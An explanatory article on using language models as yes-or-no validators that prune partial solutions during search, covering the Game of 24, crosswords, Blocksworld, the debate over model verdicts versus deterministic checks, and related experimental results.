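# Language Models as Validators of Partial Solutions: Pruning a Search by Yes-or-No Judgement

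## What it means to validate a partial solution

A validator of partial solutions is the part of a search program that judges unfinished work. The program builds an answer step by step, and after each step the validator returns a yes-or-no verdict on whether the work so far is still acceptable. If the verdict is no, the program abandons that line and tries another. For decades programmers wrote validators by hand, as short pieces of code that tested the rules of one puzzle or planning problem. Since about 2023 researchers have also used large language models, which can judge a half-finished solution in ordinary prose without anyone first turning the rules into code. The verdict may be wrong, and researchers disagree about how much a search should depend on it, partly because "acceptable" can mean several things when a solution is unfinished.

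### Search over partial solutions

The Game of 24 is small enough to show the whole procedure. A player must make 24 from four numbers, using each number exactly once and using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of 4, 9, 10 and 13, for which one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A program can reach it in three steps, each replacing two numbers with one. First, 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and finally 4 × 6 = 24.

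A *state* is the problem together with the steps taken so far. The starting numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows up to six results (one sum, one product, two differences and two quotients), so there are up to 36 possible first steps. Each first step opens a branch that splits again at the next step, and the states together form a tree with at most 3,888 complete sequences of steps.

A computer can try all of these. In most problems of interest it cannot, and it needs a way to give up on a branch early. Rejecting a single state after the first step of the Game of 24 removes up to 108 complete sequences at once. This is *pruning*: dropping a state and everything that the program could have built on it. When a state has no alternatives left to try, the program returns to the state before it, a move for which the mathematician D. H. Lehmer coined the word "backtrack" in the 1950s. In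 outline the loop looks like this:

```
search(state):
    if goal_test(state): return state
    for step in propose(state):
        new_state = state + [step]
        if validator(new_state) == False:
            continue              # prune: build nothing on new_state
        solution = search(new_state)
        if solution exists: return solution
    return nothing                # backtrack to the previous state
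```

Here `propose` is usually a language model that suggests a few next steps, since there are far too many possible continuations to list. The version above follows one branch to its end before trying another, while other programs advance several states side by side. In both designs, the validator checks each new state before it joins the states that the program will extend. A rejection is hard to undo because, as Qian, Chen and colleagues note in *PAC-CF* (2026), a work on when a search may safely drop a candidate, the program never explores the continuations of a pruned candidate unless it happens to generate that candidate again.

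The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes language-model search trees by what each node holds: the whole reasoning so far, a state paired with a single action, or a complete answer that the program rewrites. Trees of the last kind contain no partial solutions to validate.

### Sharon's formal account

Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, translated this practice into the vocabulary of classical search. A state is a sequence

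s = [z₀, z₁, …, z_t],

where z₀ is the problem prompt and every later z is a "thought", a passage of model-written text such as one equation or one move. A new step extends the state to s + [z_{t+1}].

Under this definition, the state records the steps the model wrote but does not state the situation they produced. In Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise about restacking blocks, the state is a starting description followed by a list of moves, and a validator has to work out where every block now stands. Language models keep no memory between calls, so the program must send the entire sequence each time it requests a verdict.

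Sharon separates semantic constraints from constraints on form. A constraint on form can be checked from the step alone, such as a requirement that it come from a list of allowed actions, obey a grammar, or stay under a length limit. A semantic constraint also depends on the situation at that point. Sharon's worked example starts with block A on B and B on C, and the goal is to have C on B. After two moves, A is on the table and B is on A. The model then proposes moving A onto C, moving C onto B (which reaches the goal), or moving B to the table. All three fit the template for a move, so no test of form can tell them apart. But A cannot move while B is on it, so the validator removes that candidate before the program scores the other two.

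Sharon's account of who should do this checking is less uniform. In the main text, only the search program enforces semantic constraints, by calling "an external validator" after the model generates a step. The tools listed are external verifiers, simulators and "model-based checkers". The last phrase is ambiguous because planning researchers often use "model" to mean a formal description of the domain, while readers of language-model research will think of a neural network. The appendix clearly allows a language model to do the checking. It gives four prompts that a program can use to ask a language model for new steps, an estimate of the remaining distance, a goal test, or state validation. The validation prompt is the full sequence followed by "Is this a valid partial solution?", and the model is expected to reply True or False according to whether the state is "consistent and executable".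 Sharon adds that a program can replace the model here, and that such tools typically give more reliable signals but need domain-specific work.

Most systems do not yet use explicit validators. Sharon compares twelve system-task pairings, and only four apply a semantic constraint. Only one, a system for logical inference, prunes with a validity filter. The others keep the highest-ranked states, discard states that miss a score threshold, or report no explicit pruning.

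Sharon also describes state validation as "dead-end detection", which spares the search any state that cannot lead to a valid solution. This is a much stronger requirement than "consistent and executable". But Sharon's example validator for the Game of 24 rejects division by zero and results that are not numbers, and so passes many states from which 24 cannot be reached.

### Three questions in one

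"Is this a valid partial solution?" can therefore mean at least three things: whether the steps so far are correct, whether the next step can be executed, or whether a full solution can still be reached from them. The Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13 shows how the answers can differ.

| Step | Arithmetic correct? | Both numbers available? | Can a valid solution follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 + 9 = 14", leaving 10, 13, 14 | no | yes | no |
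| "4 + 9 = 13", leaving 10, 13, 13 | yes | yes | no |
| "13 − 9 = 4", leaving 4, 4, 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| "10 − 9 = 1", proposed when 4, 4, 10 remain | yes | no | no |

Correctness is the most local of the three. A validator needs only the equation to reject "4 + 9 = 14", but it must check the equation as well as the remaining numbers. Suppose a model writes "10 − 4 = 2, leaving 2, 9, 13". These numbers add up to 24, so a validator that tests only whether they can make 24 will accept a branch that ends in a false proof.

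Executability depends on the state. The equation 10 − 9 = 1 is true, but after 13 − 9 = 4 the program has already used the 9. Planning research has an exact definition, which Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *ACPBench*, a set of test questions about actions and plans, state as follows. A state s is a set of facts. An action a has preconditions pre(a), facts it adds, add(a), and facts it deletes, del(a). The action is applicable when every precondition holds,

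pre(a) ⊆ s,

and it then produces the new state

t = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

One precondition for moving block A is that A is clear, so the move can't be executed when B is on A. A program can detect this by checking the move's preconditions one at a time. If the program has already checked every earlier step, it only has to check the newest one to establish that the whole sequence is executable.

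Whether a partial solution can still lead to a full one depends on steps not yet taken. The state with 10, 13 and 13 contains no error and breaks no rule, but it is a *dead end*. Seeing this requires checking up to 108 ways of finishing, of which the closest to 24 is 13 × 13 ÷ 10 = 16.9. The state with 4, 4 and 10 looks no better, yet it is *viable*, meaning that at least one full solution can still be reached from it.

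A validator can reject a partial solution for two reasons. The steps may already contain an error, such as a false equation, a number used twice or a block moved from under another, or they may be valid but lead nowhere, which only lookahead can show. Whether the validator needs to look ahead depends on the problem. In Blocksworld, any legal move can be reversed by another legal move, so if the number of moves is unlimited, an executable plan never reaches a dead end and checking executability is enough. In the Game of 24, each step uses up numbers that later steps can't restore, so a valid first step can make 24 unreachable.

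Lookahead is also much harder in general. Kokel and colleagues point out that deciding whether given facts are reachable from a state is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm for it stays fast as the problems grow. Planning programs often give only partial answers. One standard method ignores everything that actions delete, so a block can move to a new place and still remain in the old one. If the goal is unreachable even under these easier rules, the state is certainly a dead end, but a state that passes this test may still be one.

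Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, separated such tests in software. Their tool turns a language model's written reasoning into a tree of states and checks three conditions by program: *sound*, whether a derived result follows from the state and the rules; *viable*, whether a correct complete solution is still reachable; and *accept*, whether a finished answer is correct and complete. Soundness covers both correct arithmetic and executable actions. To check viability, the program works through the remaining numbers in the Game of 24, compares the state with the known unique solution in logic puzzles, and runs a planner in planning problems. When Li and colleagues asked human experts to review steps at which a model had abandoned a line of reasoning, they had to show them the tracked state as well, because the experts could rarely tell from the text alone whether the abandoned branch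 was still viable. The method requires checkable answers and a finite space of possibilities. Li and colleagues write that a viable branch is not well defined for open-ended reasoning and mathematical proof, so a validator's claim that such a state "can still work" cannot be checked exactly.

There is some evidence that these are separate abilities in language models too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave models from three families 1,040 planning questions of eight types and fitted statistical models to the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two underlying abilities explained the pattern better than one, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. Questions about whether an action applies and what it changes depended mainly on an ability that grew with model size and longer written reasoning, while questions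 about what is still reachable depended on one that hardly grew with either. The largest models had 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's strongest systems. It is still a reason not to assume that a model that is good at spotting illegal moves will also recognize dead ends.

The same ambiguity affects training. A process reward model is trained to score single reasoning steps, while a value model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) draws this distinction and warns that a common way of labelling training data blurs it. Developers have a model complete a solution many times from a given step, then label the step by how often the final answer is right. This method would label "4 + 9 = 13" a bad step because every continuation from it fails, even though the equation is true.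 A model trained on such labels learns something about viability, although its scores are meant to measure correctness.

### Scores and tests of finished solutions

Two other components of a search resemble a validator and often run on the same language model. One is a score that ranks states. A validator judges each state on its own merits, whereas whether a ranking keeps a state depends on how the other states score. Qian and colleagues give a constructed example with the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8. Three possible first steps leave 7, 8, 12, or 7, 8, 2, or 4, 7, 1, and a model scores them 82, 80 and 76. Only the third, which has the lowest score, can reach 24, by way of 7 − 1 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. A program that keeps the best two loses the solution, even though no component judged that state to be invalid. A ranking will also keep an invalid state if the other states score even lower.

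Validity judgements and heuristic scores can be hard to tell apart, because a program can turn a score into a yes or no by setting a threshold. Sharon treats a two-valued judgement as the limiting case in which a heuristic score becomes a validity filter. But a low score may mean only that a state looks unpromising, in which case the threshold discards states for that reason rather than because they are invalid. Which of the two a system has depends on what its prompt specified or what its training labels measured, not on the form of its output.

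The other related task is the goal test, which applies to finished solutions. Wei and colleagues describe systems that give intermediate states almost no reward and evaluate only the end of each branch. Such a test needs no lookahead. Kokel and colleagues sort a finished sequence of actions into four cases: it contains a malformed action, it is well formed but not applicable, it is applicable but misses the goal, or it is a plan. A program can distinguish these cases by executing the sequence from the start and comparing the result with the goal.

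For a partial solution, the third of those outcomes, an applicable sequence that has not reached the goal, is normal. In Sharon's Blocksworld example, the goal test returns False after two moves, and the search rightly continues. Sharon remarks that a goal test can often be extended into a state validator. The extension must keep the rules but drop the requirement that the goal already hold. If the validator is also to catch dead ends, the extension must add some form of lookahead.

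### False prunes and false passes

Measured against what the search needs, a Boolean verdict can go wrong in two ways.

| | The state is viable | The state is invalid or a dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Validator returns yes | correct pass | false pass |
| Validator returns no | false prune | correct prune |

Rejecting "13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4, 10" is a *false prune*, and accepting "4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13, 13" is a *false pass*. A false prune can remove the only solution from the search, but the search may still detect a false pass at a later step.

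The literature has no settled names for these errors, and "false positive" can mean either one. In a paper where "valid" is the positive answer, a false positive is a bad state that the validator accepted. In a paper about error detection, where "error found" is the positive answer, it is a good state that the validator rejected. "False negative" is ambiguous in the same way. Li and colleagues use the clearer term "False Rejection" for when a model rejects, for a false reason, a hypothesis that could still lead to a correct solution.

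Published accuracy figures also need care because a model can have a low error rate on one of the three questions and still make many wrong decisions about which branches to keep. Suppose the model is asked only whether the arithmetic is right, and it returns True for "4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13, 13". An experiment on step correctness would count that reply as correct, but for the search it is a false pass.

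*CORE* (2026) presents a search method that records combinations of decisions that no valid solution contains, so that the program can skip every later branch that includes them. The method is guaranteed to return a solution whenever one exists. The proof assumes, among other things, that the verifier makes no false prunes, meaning that it never rejects a prefix of a valid solution, though it may fail to catch some bad partial states. The proof also requires a final scorer that accepts exactly the valid complete solutions, and enough time for the search to finish.

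Classical backtracking builds the same asymmetry into its rejection test, which may reject a state only if no extension can succeed and must let doubtful states through. A prompt that permits only True or False gives a language model no such default. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists five moves available to a program that controls a solution process: commit, verify, branch, roll back and abstain. A model limited to True or False cannot abstain, so it must answer yes or no even when it is uncertain, and in the loop above a no ends the branch.

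## The case for letting the model's rough verdict prune

A model that can answer only True or False will sometimes reject a viable state. But a program that checks the condition may not exist, a trained scorer needs labelled examples that someone has to collect, and a search that never prunes may use up its budget before it reaches a solution. The model's verdict can therefore be the best option available, provided that pruning on it helps the search more than it harms it.

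### Conditions without a checking program

Creative writing is the clearest example. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 four random sentences and asked for a passage of four paragraphs, each ending in one of them. A program can check the endings, but it has no rule for judging coherence. In their tree search, the model writes five plans and votes five times on which is best, and the program drops the other four. The model then writes five passages from the winning plan and votes again. Some of the researchers compared these passages with ones from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in one pass without branching. Without knowing which method had produced which passage, they preferred tree search in 41 of 100 pairs and chain-of-thought in 21.

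The voting may not account for all of the improvement. When the model revised a passage it had written directly, the average coherence rating, also given by GPT-4, rose from 6.19 to 7.67 out of 10, slightly above the 7.56 for the tree search. Sharon adds that without a formal criterion the program drops plans for ranking lower, though a lower rank does not make a plan invalid, and calls this kind of pruning unsound.

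In laboratory work, too, the number of possible routes in an experimental plan can grow exponentially. The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes language models that discard unlikely options using something like a chemist's intuition. It also describes ChemCrow, in which a model consults specialized chemistry tools to avoid unfeasible routes. A project can therefore check some conditions by the model's judgement and others with programs.

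Even logic problems can be hard to program when they are written in ordinary English. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models*, point out that a translation into formal logic may use different predicates for "can fly" in different sentences, which breaks the proof. Words such as "most", "might" and "believe" need richer logics that experts find hard to write. In one problem from FOLIO, a collection of logic exercises, the premises include the fact that the architect Zaha Hadid was born in 1950, and the solver must decide whether she was born in 1982. A human reader would answer "False", but the formal system labelled the answer "Unknown" because no premise stated that people are born only once.

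That example is striking but not typical. Zhang and colleagues removed 74 faulty problems from the 534 they tested, and in only 9 of those 74 was common knowledge missing or contradicted. Another 37 were too ambiguous to have a definite answer, which makes them hard for any validator, and 24 had wrong answers.

A prompted judge is also quick to set up. Yao and colleagues contrast it with Deep Blue, a chess program whose evaluation rules people wrote by hand, and AlphaGo, a Go program that learned its evaluations. A language model needs only a description of the task and perhaps a few examples.

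### How accurate the verdict has to be

Yao and colleagues write that such judgements "only need to be approximately helpful for decision making". One reason is that the reductions multiply from step to step. In the Game of 24, a validator that removed half the states after each of the three steps would leave 486 of the 3,888 sequences.

Many problems also have more than one path to the same answer. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a program that wrongly rejects 13 − 9 = 4 as a first step can still start with 10 − 4 = 6 and then subtract 9 from 13. A false prune makes the search fail only if it removes the last path, or if the validator makes the same mistake on every path.

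Another argument is that a search does not need exact estimates from the model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning*, tested models on travel, course and fitness planning. They found models much better at comparing incomplete solutions than at producing correct plans, and argue that an ordering of the candidates is enough to guide a search. For example, a model may have to solve a whole timetable to estimate how many changes a half-finished one still needs, but it can more easily notice that one of two timetables contains a course that no longer fits. However, an ordering supports a weaker use of the verdict than pruning, because it shows which state to extend first but not which states the program can safely discard.

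### The Game of 24

*Tree of Thoughts* is the founding case for this view, and its best-known result comes from the Game of 24. Yao and colleagues took 1,362 puzzles sorted by how long people need to solve them and tested GPT-4 on numbers 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard. The search works as follows:

1. The model sees the numbers that remain and proposes several next steps.
2. For each resulting state, a second prompt asks whether the remaining numbers can reach 24, and the model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
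3. The program asks this three times for each state and combines the answers into a value.
4. It keeps the five states with the highest values and repeats the process until three steps are complete.

The prompt encourages two quick tests. The model can try a few combinations, such as adding 5, 5 and 14 to get 24. It can also judge whether the numbers are a plausible size; 1, 2 and 3, for example, are too small to reach 24. If neither test settles the matter, the model can answer "maybe", an option that a True-or-False prompt lacks, and the state remains a candidate.

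The search solved 74% of the puzzles, and chain-of-thought prompting solved 4%. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had failed after the first step, and they could not recover because the method doesn't backtrack. Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts. When Yao and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought per puzzle and counted a success if any one was right, they solved 49%. Those 100 chains cost $0.47 per puzzle, and the tree search cost $0.74. A search that kept only one state at each step solved 45%.

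To see whether proposing or judging mattered more, they also gave the two jobs to different models, with GPT-3.5 as the weaker one.

| | GPT-4 judges | GPT-3.5 judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 proposes | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 proposes | 31% | 19% |

Using a weaker judge lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points, while using a weaker proposer lowered it by 43. This is the experiment's best support for the claim that a rough verdict is good enough. But the program in this task only ranks states and keeps the best five, even if the model called some of them "impossible". Yao and colleagues mention trimming the five in such cases only as a possible improvement. A program can also check answers to the Game of 24, as *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) does with an ordinary mathematics library.

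### Crosswords, with and without pruning

In the crossword experiment, the model's verdict can end a branch. Each puzzle is a five-by-five grid with five clues across and five down. The program fills in one word at a time, starting with the words the model is most confident about, and later words cannot change letters already in place.

After filling in each word, the program works out which letters are fixed in the remaining answers. For example, if the first two words across are "tasks" and "motor", the first word down must begin with "tm". The program then asks the model whether each remaining clue can still have an answer that fits its fixed letters. If the model judges even one clue "impossible", the program prunes the state and backtracks to the next candidate word. It stops after 100 steps and prints the deepest state it has explored.

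Yao and colleagues ran this on 20 puzzles and then removed one component at a time. They also used the correct answers to pick the best state the full search had visited, and scored that state.

| Version | Correct letters | Correct words | Puzzles solved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 78% | 60% | 4 |
| Full search, best visited state | 82.4% | 67.5% | 7 |
| Without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 1 |
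| Without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 1 |

Chain-of-thought prompting got 15.6% of the words right. Pruning the search appears to help a lot, raising the share of correct words from 41.5% to 60% and the number of solved puzzles from one to four.

The comparison of solved puzzles is unclear because it depends on which state the program prints. A search without pruning goes deep into bad branches, so its deepest state is often wrong. It reached the correct solution in four puzzles but printed only one of them, while the search with pruning reached it in seven. The pruned search could not solve three of those four puzzles within 100 steps. If "solve" here means reaching the solution, whether or not the program prints it, pruning gained six puzzles and lost three.

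Twenty puzzles are enough to show that pruning can help the program find solutions before it runs out of steps, and that it can also cut off solutions the program could have reached. They are too few to show which effect is larger. If pruning made no difference, a split at least as uneven as six to three would still occur about half the time. The word scores seem stronger evidence, at 120 correct words out of 200 against 83, but words in the same grid share letters and tend to be right or wrong together, so the experiment has far fewer than 200 independent trials. The search was also limited to 100 steps, and a higher limit would have given the unpruned search more time to recover from bad branches.

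Yao and colleagues traced some of the false prunes to rare and obsolete words in the small crosswords. One grid used "agend", an old form of "agendum", which GPT-4 took for a misspelling of "agenda". The model sometimes judged a word "impossible" even when the grid was already correctly solved.

Because a single "impossible" ends the branch, one such error is enough to discard a viable state. If the model wrongly ruled out a fillable clue 5% of the time, and its errors were independent, a viable state with eight open clues would have a 34% chance of rejection. A model that does not know the word "agend" will probably give the same answer if asked again. Yao and colleagues suggest looking words up in an outside source and conclude that better pruning rules are critical for this task.

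### Three other systems from 2023

Three more systems from the same year prompted a language model with similar questions about unfinished work, but they differed in what its answers could decide.

Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, extend several chains of reasoning side by side. From each chain the model writes several possible next steps. The same model then answers a multiple-choice question about whether the new step is correct, and the program reads off the probability of option A, "correct". This confidence, C, is combined with P, the probability that the model assigned to the step when writing it, over all steps so far:

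E = ∏ P^λ · C^(1−λ)

The weight λ was 0.5, so both counted equally. The program then randomly selects which chains to keep, with probability proportional to exp(E/τ). A low τ favours the highest-scoring chains almost exclusively, while a high τ gives weaker chains a better chance. No value of C removes a chain by itself, so the method ranks chains with some randomness.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using both signals raised accuracy with a single chain from 72.0% to 80.2%. Using only one gave 74.5% or 77.1%, though the paper's formula and text disagree on which figure belongs to which signal. The method also increased the number of tokens (words or parts of words) used per problem from about 300 to 27,700. In a fairer test with roughly equal budgets and a smaller model, Llama 2, it scored 46.1%, compared with 41.8% for a majority vote over independent attempts.

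Pruning by the model's verdict did not help on questions of everyday knowledge. At equal budgets, it scored 70.6% against 71.0% on StrategyQA and 74.0% against 74.4% on CommonsenseQA. Xie and colleagues found that the scores of right and wrong answers differed clearly in arithmetic but hardly at all in commonsense reasoning. This weakens the argument for using the verdict where no checking program exists, because the verdict was least informative on the kind of question for which such a program is hardest to write. Short reasoning chains may partly explain the result, since the gains on both kinds of task grew with the number of steps.

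Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, built a system called Reasoning via Planning. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree in repeated rounds and spends more of them on steps that have done well. The model proposes steps, predicts the situation each would produce, and can answer the question "Is this reasoning step correct?" The program uses the probability of "Yes" as a reward, continues to the end of the line, and passes the rewards back to the earlier steps. In each round it chooses the step a from state s with the highest value of

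Q(s, a) + w · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)),

where Q is the estimated future reward, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s, a) counts visits to the state that the step leads to, and w sets how strongly the program favours neglected steps. A poor verdict lowers Q. But as the program visits the alternatives, the second term grows for the step it has neglected, and the search may come back to it. The verdict therefore ranks and does not reject, although with only 10 or 20 rounds a badly rated step may never get another turn.

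The value of the verdict varied with the task. On the first 300 GSM8K problems, adding the model's verdict on whether a sub-question was helpful raised accuracy from 35.0% to 41.0% with one round of search, but only from 44.7% to 45.0% with ten. The main Blocksworld runs did not use the verdict. Adding it raised success from 88% to 91%, and using it as the only reward gave 14%. Hao and colleagues explain that judging a Blocksworld move itself takes several steps of reasoning. The system instead excluded illegal moves by listing only the actions that the rules allowed in the current state.

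Cumulative Reasoning, a system by Zhang and colleagues, uses the model's verdict to reject steps. The model is first prompted as a proposer to derive a new proposition from the premises. It is then prompted as a verifier and must reply True or False on whether the deduction is valid. The program stores the proposition only if the answer is True. Under a third prompt, the model decides when the store contains enough to answer the question. For the Game of 24, one verifier prompt has the model check whether a step is arithmetically correct and uses two available numbers, and another has it check whether 24 is still reachable. Both checks end in "Valid" or "Invalid".

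| System | What the program takes from the model | Can one bad verdict remove a state or step? |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, Game of 24 | sure, maybe or impossible, turned into a value | no, it keeps the best five |
| Yao and colleagues, crosswords | whether each remaining clue is possible | yes, with the whole branch |
| Xie and colleagues | probability of "correct" | no, it lowers the chance of selection |
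| Hao and colleagues | probability of "Yes" | no, it lowers the reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | True or False, Valid or Invalid | yes, the program never stores the step |

Cumulative Reasoning also provides a larger test of a Boolean verdict than the crosswords. On the 534 FOLIO problems, GPT-3.5 scored 73.03% with the verifier and 64.23% without it, a difference of about 47 problems, which is too large to attribute to chance. But the verifier's contribution depended on the rest of the system. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the verifier and the random choice of premises, the score was 67.23%, higher than when they removed only the verifier.

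False rejections do less harm in this design than in the crosswords. If the verifier wrongly rejects a deduction, everything already in the store remains available and the proposer can make the same deduction again. The logic experiments therefore show that a rough verdict can usefully filter steps, but they provide little evidence of how often it can safely prune a whole subtree.

In the Game of 24, the system solved 98% of the same 100 puzzles while visiting about 15 states, compared with 74% and about 62 for *Tree of Thoughts*. The two programs also generate states differently, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the verifier. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method does at least as well as tree search under certain assumptions. One of these is a nearly perfect verifier, for which they suggest a code interpreter or a proof checker, so the theorem doesn't support using a rough one.

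### Prompted pruning in 2025 and 2026

The success rates of these four systems are out of date, because the experiments ran on the 2023 version of GPT-4 and on GPT-3.5, Codex and early LLaMA models, all long since overtaken. Their designs have lasted better, because a stronger model still has to spend computation on every branch it explores. Wei and colleagues name the amount of computation and the quality of the scores that guide the search as the two major bottlenecks for tree search in 2026, and they call for "aggressive pruning" to reduce the computation. Poor scores can mislead a search so badly that exploring more lowers accuracy, so a rough verdict stops being helpful if its quality is too low.

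The largest recent saving comes from *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026), in which a prompted model judges whether each state is new and the program drops those that are not. In the best configurations, the search pruned most states and used up to 20 times fewer tokens, yet still found valid solutions with no loss of performance. But the method was unstable and needed laborious adjustment. Judging whether a state is new is also easier than judging whether it is valid or viable. Most of the pruning came from recognizing duplicates, and dropping a true duplicate loses no solutions because the program can still reach them from the copy it keeps.

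Qian and colleagues report smaller gains from a more cautious method. They run the original search first, then use a verifier to find which candidates led to solutions, and measure how far the model's scores for those candidates had fallen behind the leader's. They use this to decide how large a gap justifies dropping a candidate. In one test, on a tree search for tool use, the method needed 18.95% fewer requests to the model and 23.76% fewer tokens.

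Research agents, which split a question into smaller queries and search for sources on each, come closest to the situation this argument describes. No program can determine in advance whether a query will turn up anything useful. In *Not Worth Another Token* (2026), a language model receives the question, the context and the candidate queries before the agent retrieves anything, and returns an expected gain, a probability of keeping each query, or a decision to keep or prune. If the model wrongly prunes a query, the agent may never look at a source it needed, whereas wrongly keeping one adds a single search.

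## The case for letting only deterministic checks reject a state

It is easier to decide whether a robot arm can lift a block with another block on top of it than whether a search query is worth sending, because a few lines of code can apply the rules for lifting blocks. Some researchers hold that where such code can be written, only it should be allowed to reject a state. In this approach, the language model suggests steps and a *deterministic check* removes the bad ones. The check is a program that decides whether a formally stated condition holds and gives the same answer each time.

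### Models propose, critics decide

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, set out this view at length. They describe a language model as an approximate source of knowledge. It can suggest plausible plans in almost any field, but nothing about how it works ensures that a suggestion is correct. They therefore propose a loop:

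1. The model writes a candidate plan.
2. A set of critics examines it. Hard critics test correctness, such as the order of causes, the timing and the use of resources. Soft critics judge style and preference.
3. If a critic objects, a controller program turns the objections into a new prompt, which may contain only "try again" or may list every fault, and the model writes another candidate.
4. When all the hard critics approve, the program returns the plan.

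A language model may act as a soft critic but never as a hard one. Any guarantee that the returned plan is correct comes from the hard critics. The loop finds a plan only if the model proposes a correct one at some point.

In experiments from 2023, the loop ran for up to 15 rounds with a plan-checking program called VAL as the critic. It solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages. When the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and actions, it solved only about 10% of Blocksworld problems. The few plans it returned were still correct, because VAL had approved each of them.

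Later results weaken the claim in the paper's title. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested newer reasoning models on Blocksworld and a navigation task. Overall, models that wrote plans directly did better than models that wrote a formal description for a planning program to solve. The case for outside critics now depends less on models being poor planners and more on the guarantee those critics provide.

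That guarantee covers finished plans and does not by itself show what should prune unfinished ones. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a work on controlling the programs that models write, proves that a search returns only correct outputs if it tests each finished output soundly, however unreliable its tests of unfinished ones. A model's wrong verdicts on unfinished outputs therefore can't get a wrong answer past a sound final critic, but they can remove the right answer before it reaches the critic. The argument for letting only programs reject states is that a correct rule, correctly applied, never removes the right answer.

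### Why checking may not be easier for a model

People often expect a model to be better at checking solutions than at finding them, because algorithms for many problems can check a solution faster than they can find one. Suppose the task is to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Checking a finished map means looking at each border once, but nobody knows a method for finding a colouring that stays fast on every large map.

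Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, accepts that checking a solution can be easier than finding one for algorithms, but denies that the same holds for language models. A checking program runs a short procedure. A language model that immediately answers True or False uses about the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard, so the existence of a short procedure doesn't help it. If the model is retrieving something that resembles an answer, its accuracy depends on what it has seen in training. Kambhampati and colleagues add that training on correct solutions is no reason to expect good criticism, because a model would also need examples of corrections. In their studies, letting GPT-4 criticize its own answers made the results worse.

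This argument is weaker against a model that reasons in writing before it answers, since such a model can check the borders one by one. Kambhampati and colleagues object in a footnote that asking for written reasoning changes the original question, but a search program can still ask for it. The complexity argument therefore doesn't settle whether such a model can check a state reliably. A short procedure exists, but only measurement can show how faithfully a model follows it.

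Checking an unfinished solution for broken rules is easier than solving the problem, but checking it for dead ends is not, even for ordinary algorithms. When colouring a map, a program can quickly check that no neighbouring regions coloured so far share a colour. Deciding whether the rest of the map can still be coloured is about as hard as the whole problem. If a fast test for this existed, a program could colour one region at a time, keep only colours that passed the test, and finish without backtracking.

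### Stepping through a plan

VAL uses a domain description written in PDDL, a formal language for specifying each action's preconditions and effects. It starts from the initial facts, tests the first action's preconditions, applies its effects, and moves on to the next action.

An example from Huang and colleagues begins with a red block on a blue one and a yellow block beside them on the table. The goal is to reverse the red and blue blocks. Suppose a model proposes three actions:

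| Action | Preconditions | Do they hold? | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| unstack red from blue | red is on blue, nothing is on red, the hand is empty | yes | the hand holds red, nothing is on blue |
| put down red | the hand holds red | yes | all three blocks are on the table, the hand is empty |
| stack blue on red | the hand holds blue, nothing is on red | no | none, the check stops here |

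The third action fails because the model left out picking up the blue block. A person reading the plan might miss the omission because the intention is obvious. A search can use the same procedure on every partial plan by omitting the final comparison with the goal.

VAL calculates the positions of the blocks as it goes, so it can work from states that hold only the steps, which is Sharon's definition of a state. But it needs each step in exact notation. Kambhampati and colleagues use a language model to translate the steps into that notation and a syntax checker to catch malformed output.

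### When no candidate is left

Constraint programming can detect some dead ends. The program treats each open choice as a variable and keeps a list, called a domain, of the values that variable can still take. After each step, it removes values that can no longer satisfy the constraints, a process called *constraint propagation*. If a domain becomes empty, the current state cannot lead to a solution built from the values originally listed, and the program backtracks.

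*Large Language Model Meets Constraint Propagation* (Bonlarron, De Maria and colleagues, 2025) applies this to writing sentences of a fixed length. A language model generates candidates for the next word, and BERT, a model that fills gaps in text, generates candidates for the words after it.

Suppose two words remain to be chosen and must use the ten remaining letters. If the candidates for the first word have two, three or five letters, and those for the second have three or four, the longest pair has only nine letters. Propagation therefore removes every candidate, and the program backtracks without writing either word. If the program had candidates only for the first word, it would have to choose one before it could detect that nothing fits.

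In a single run on sentences of exactly 82 characters, previewing later words raised the number of solutions from 4 to 10 and lowered the calls to the main model from 456 to 359, but added 32 calls to BERT. On a harder task with two sentences, the search backtracked 447 times and found no solutions without a preview, but found two with one. Previewing did not always reduce the number of backtracks, and single runs give only a rough idea of the gain.

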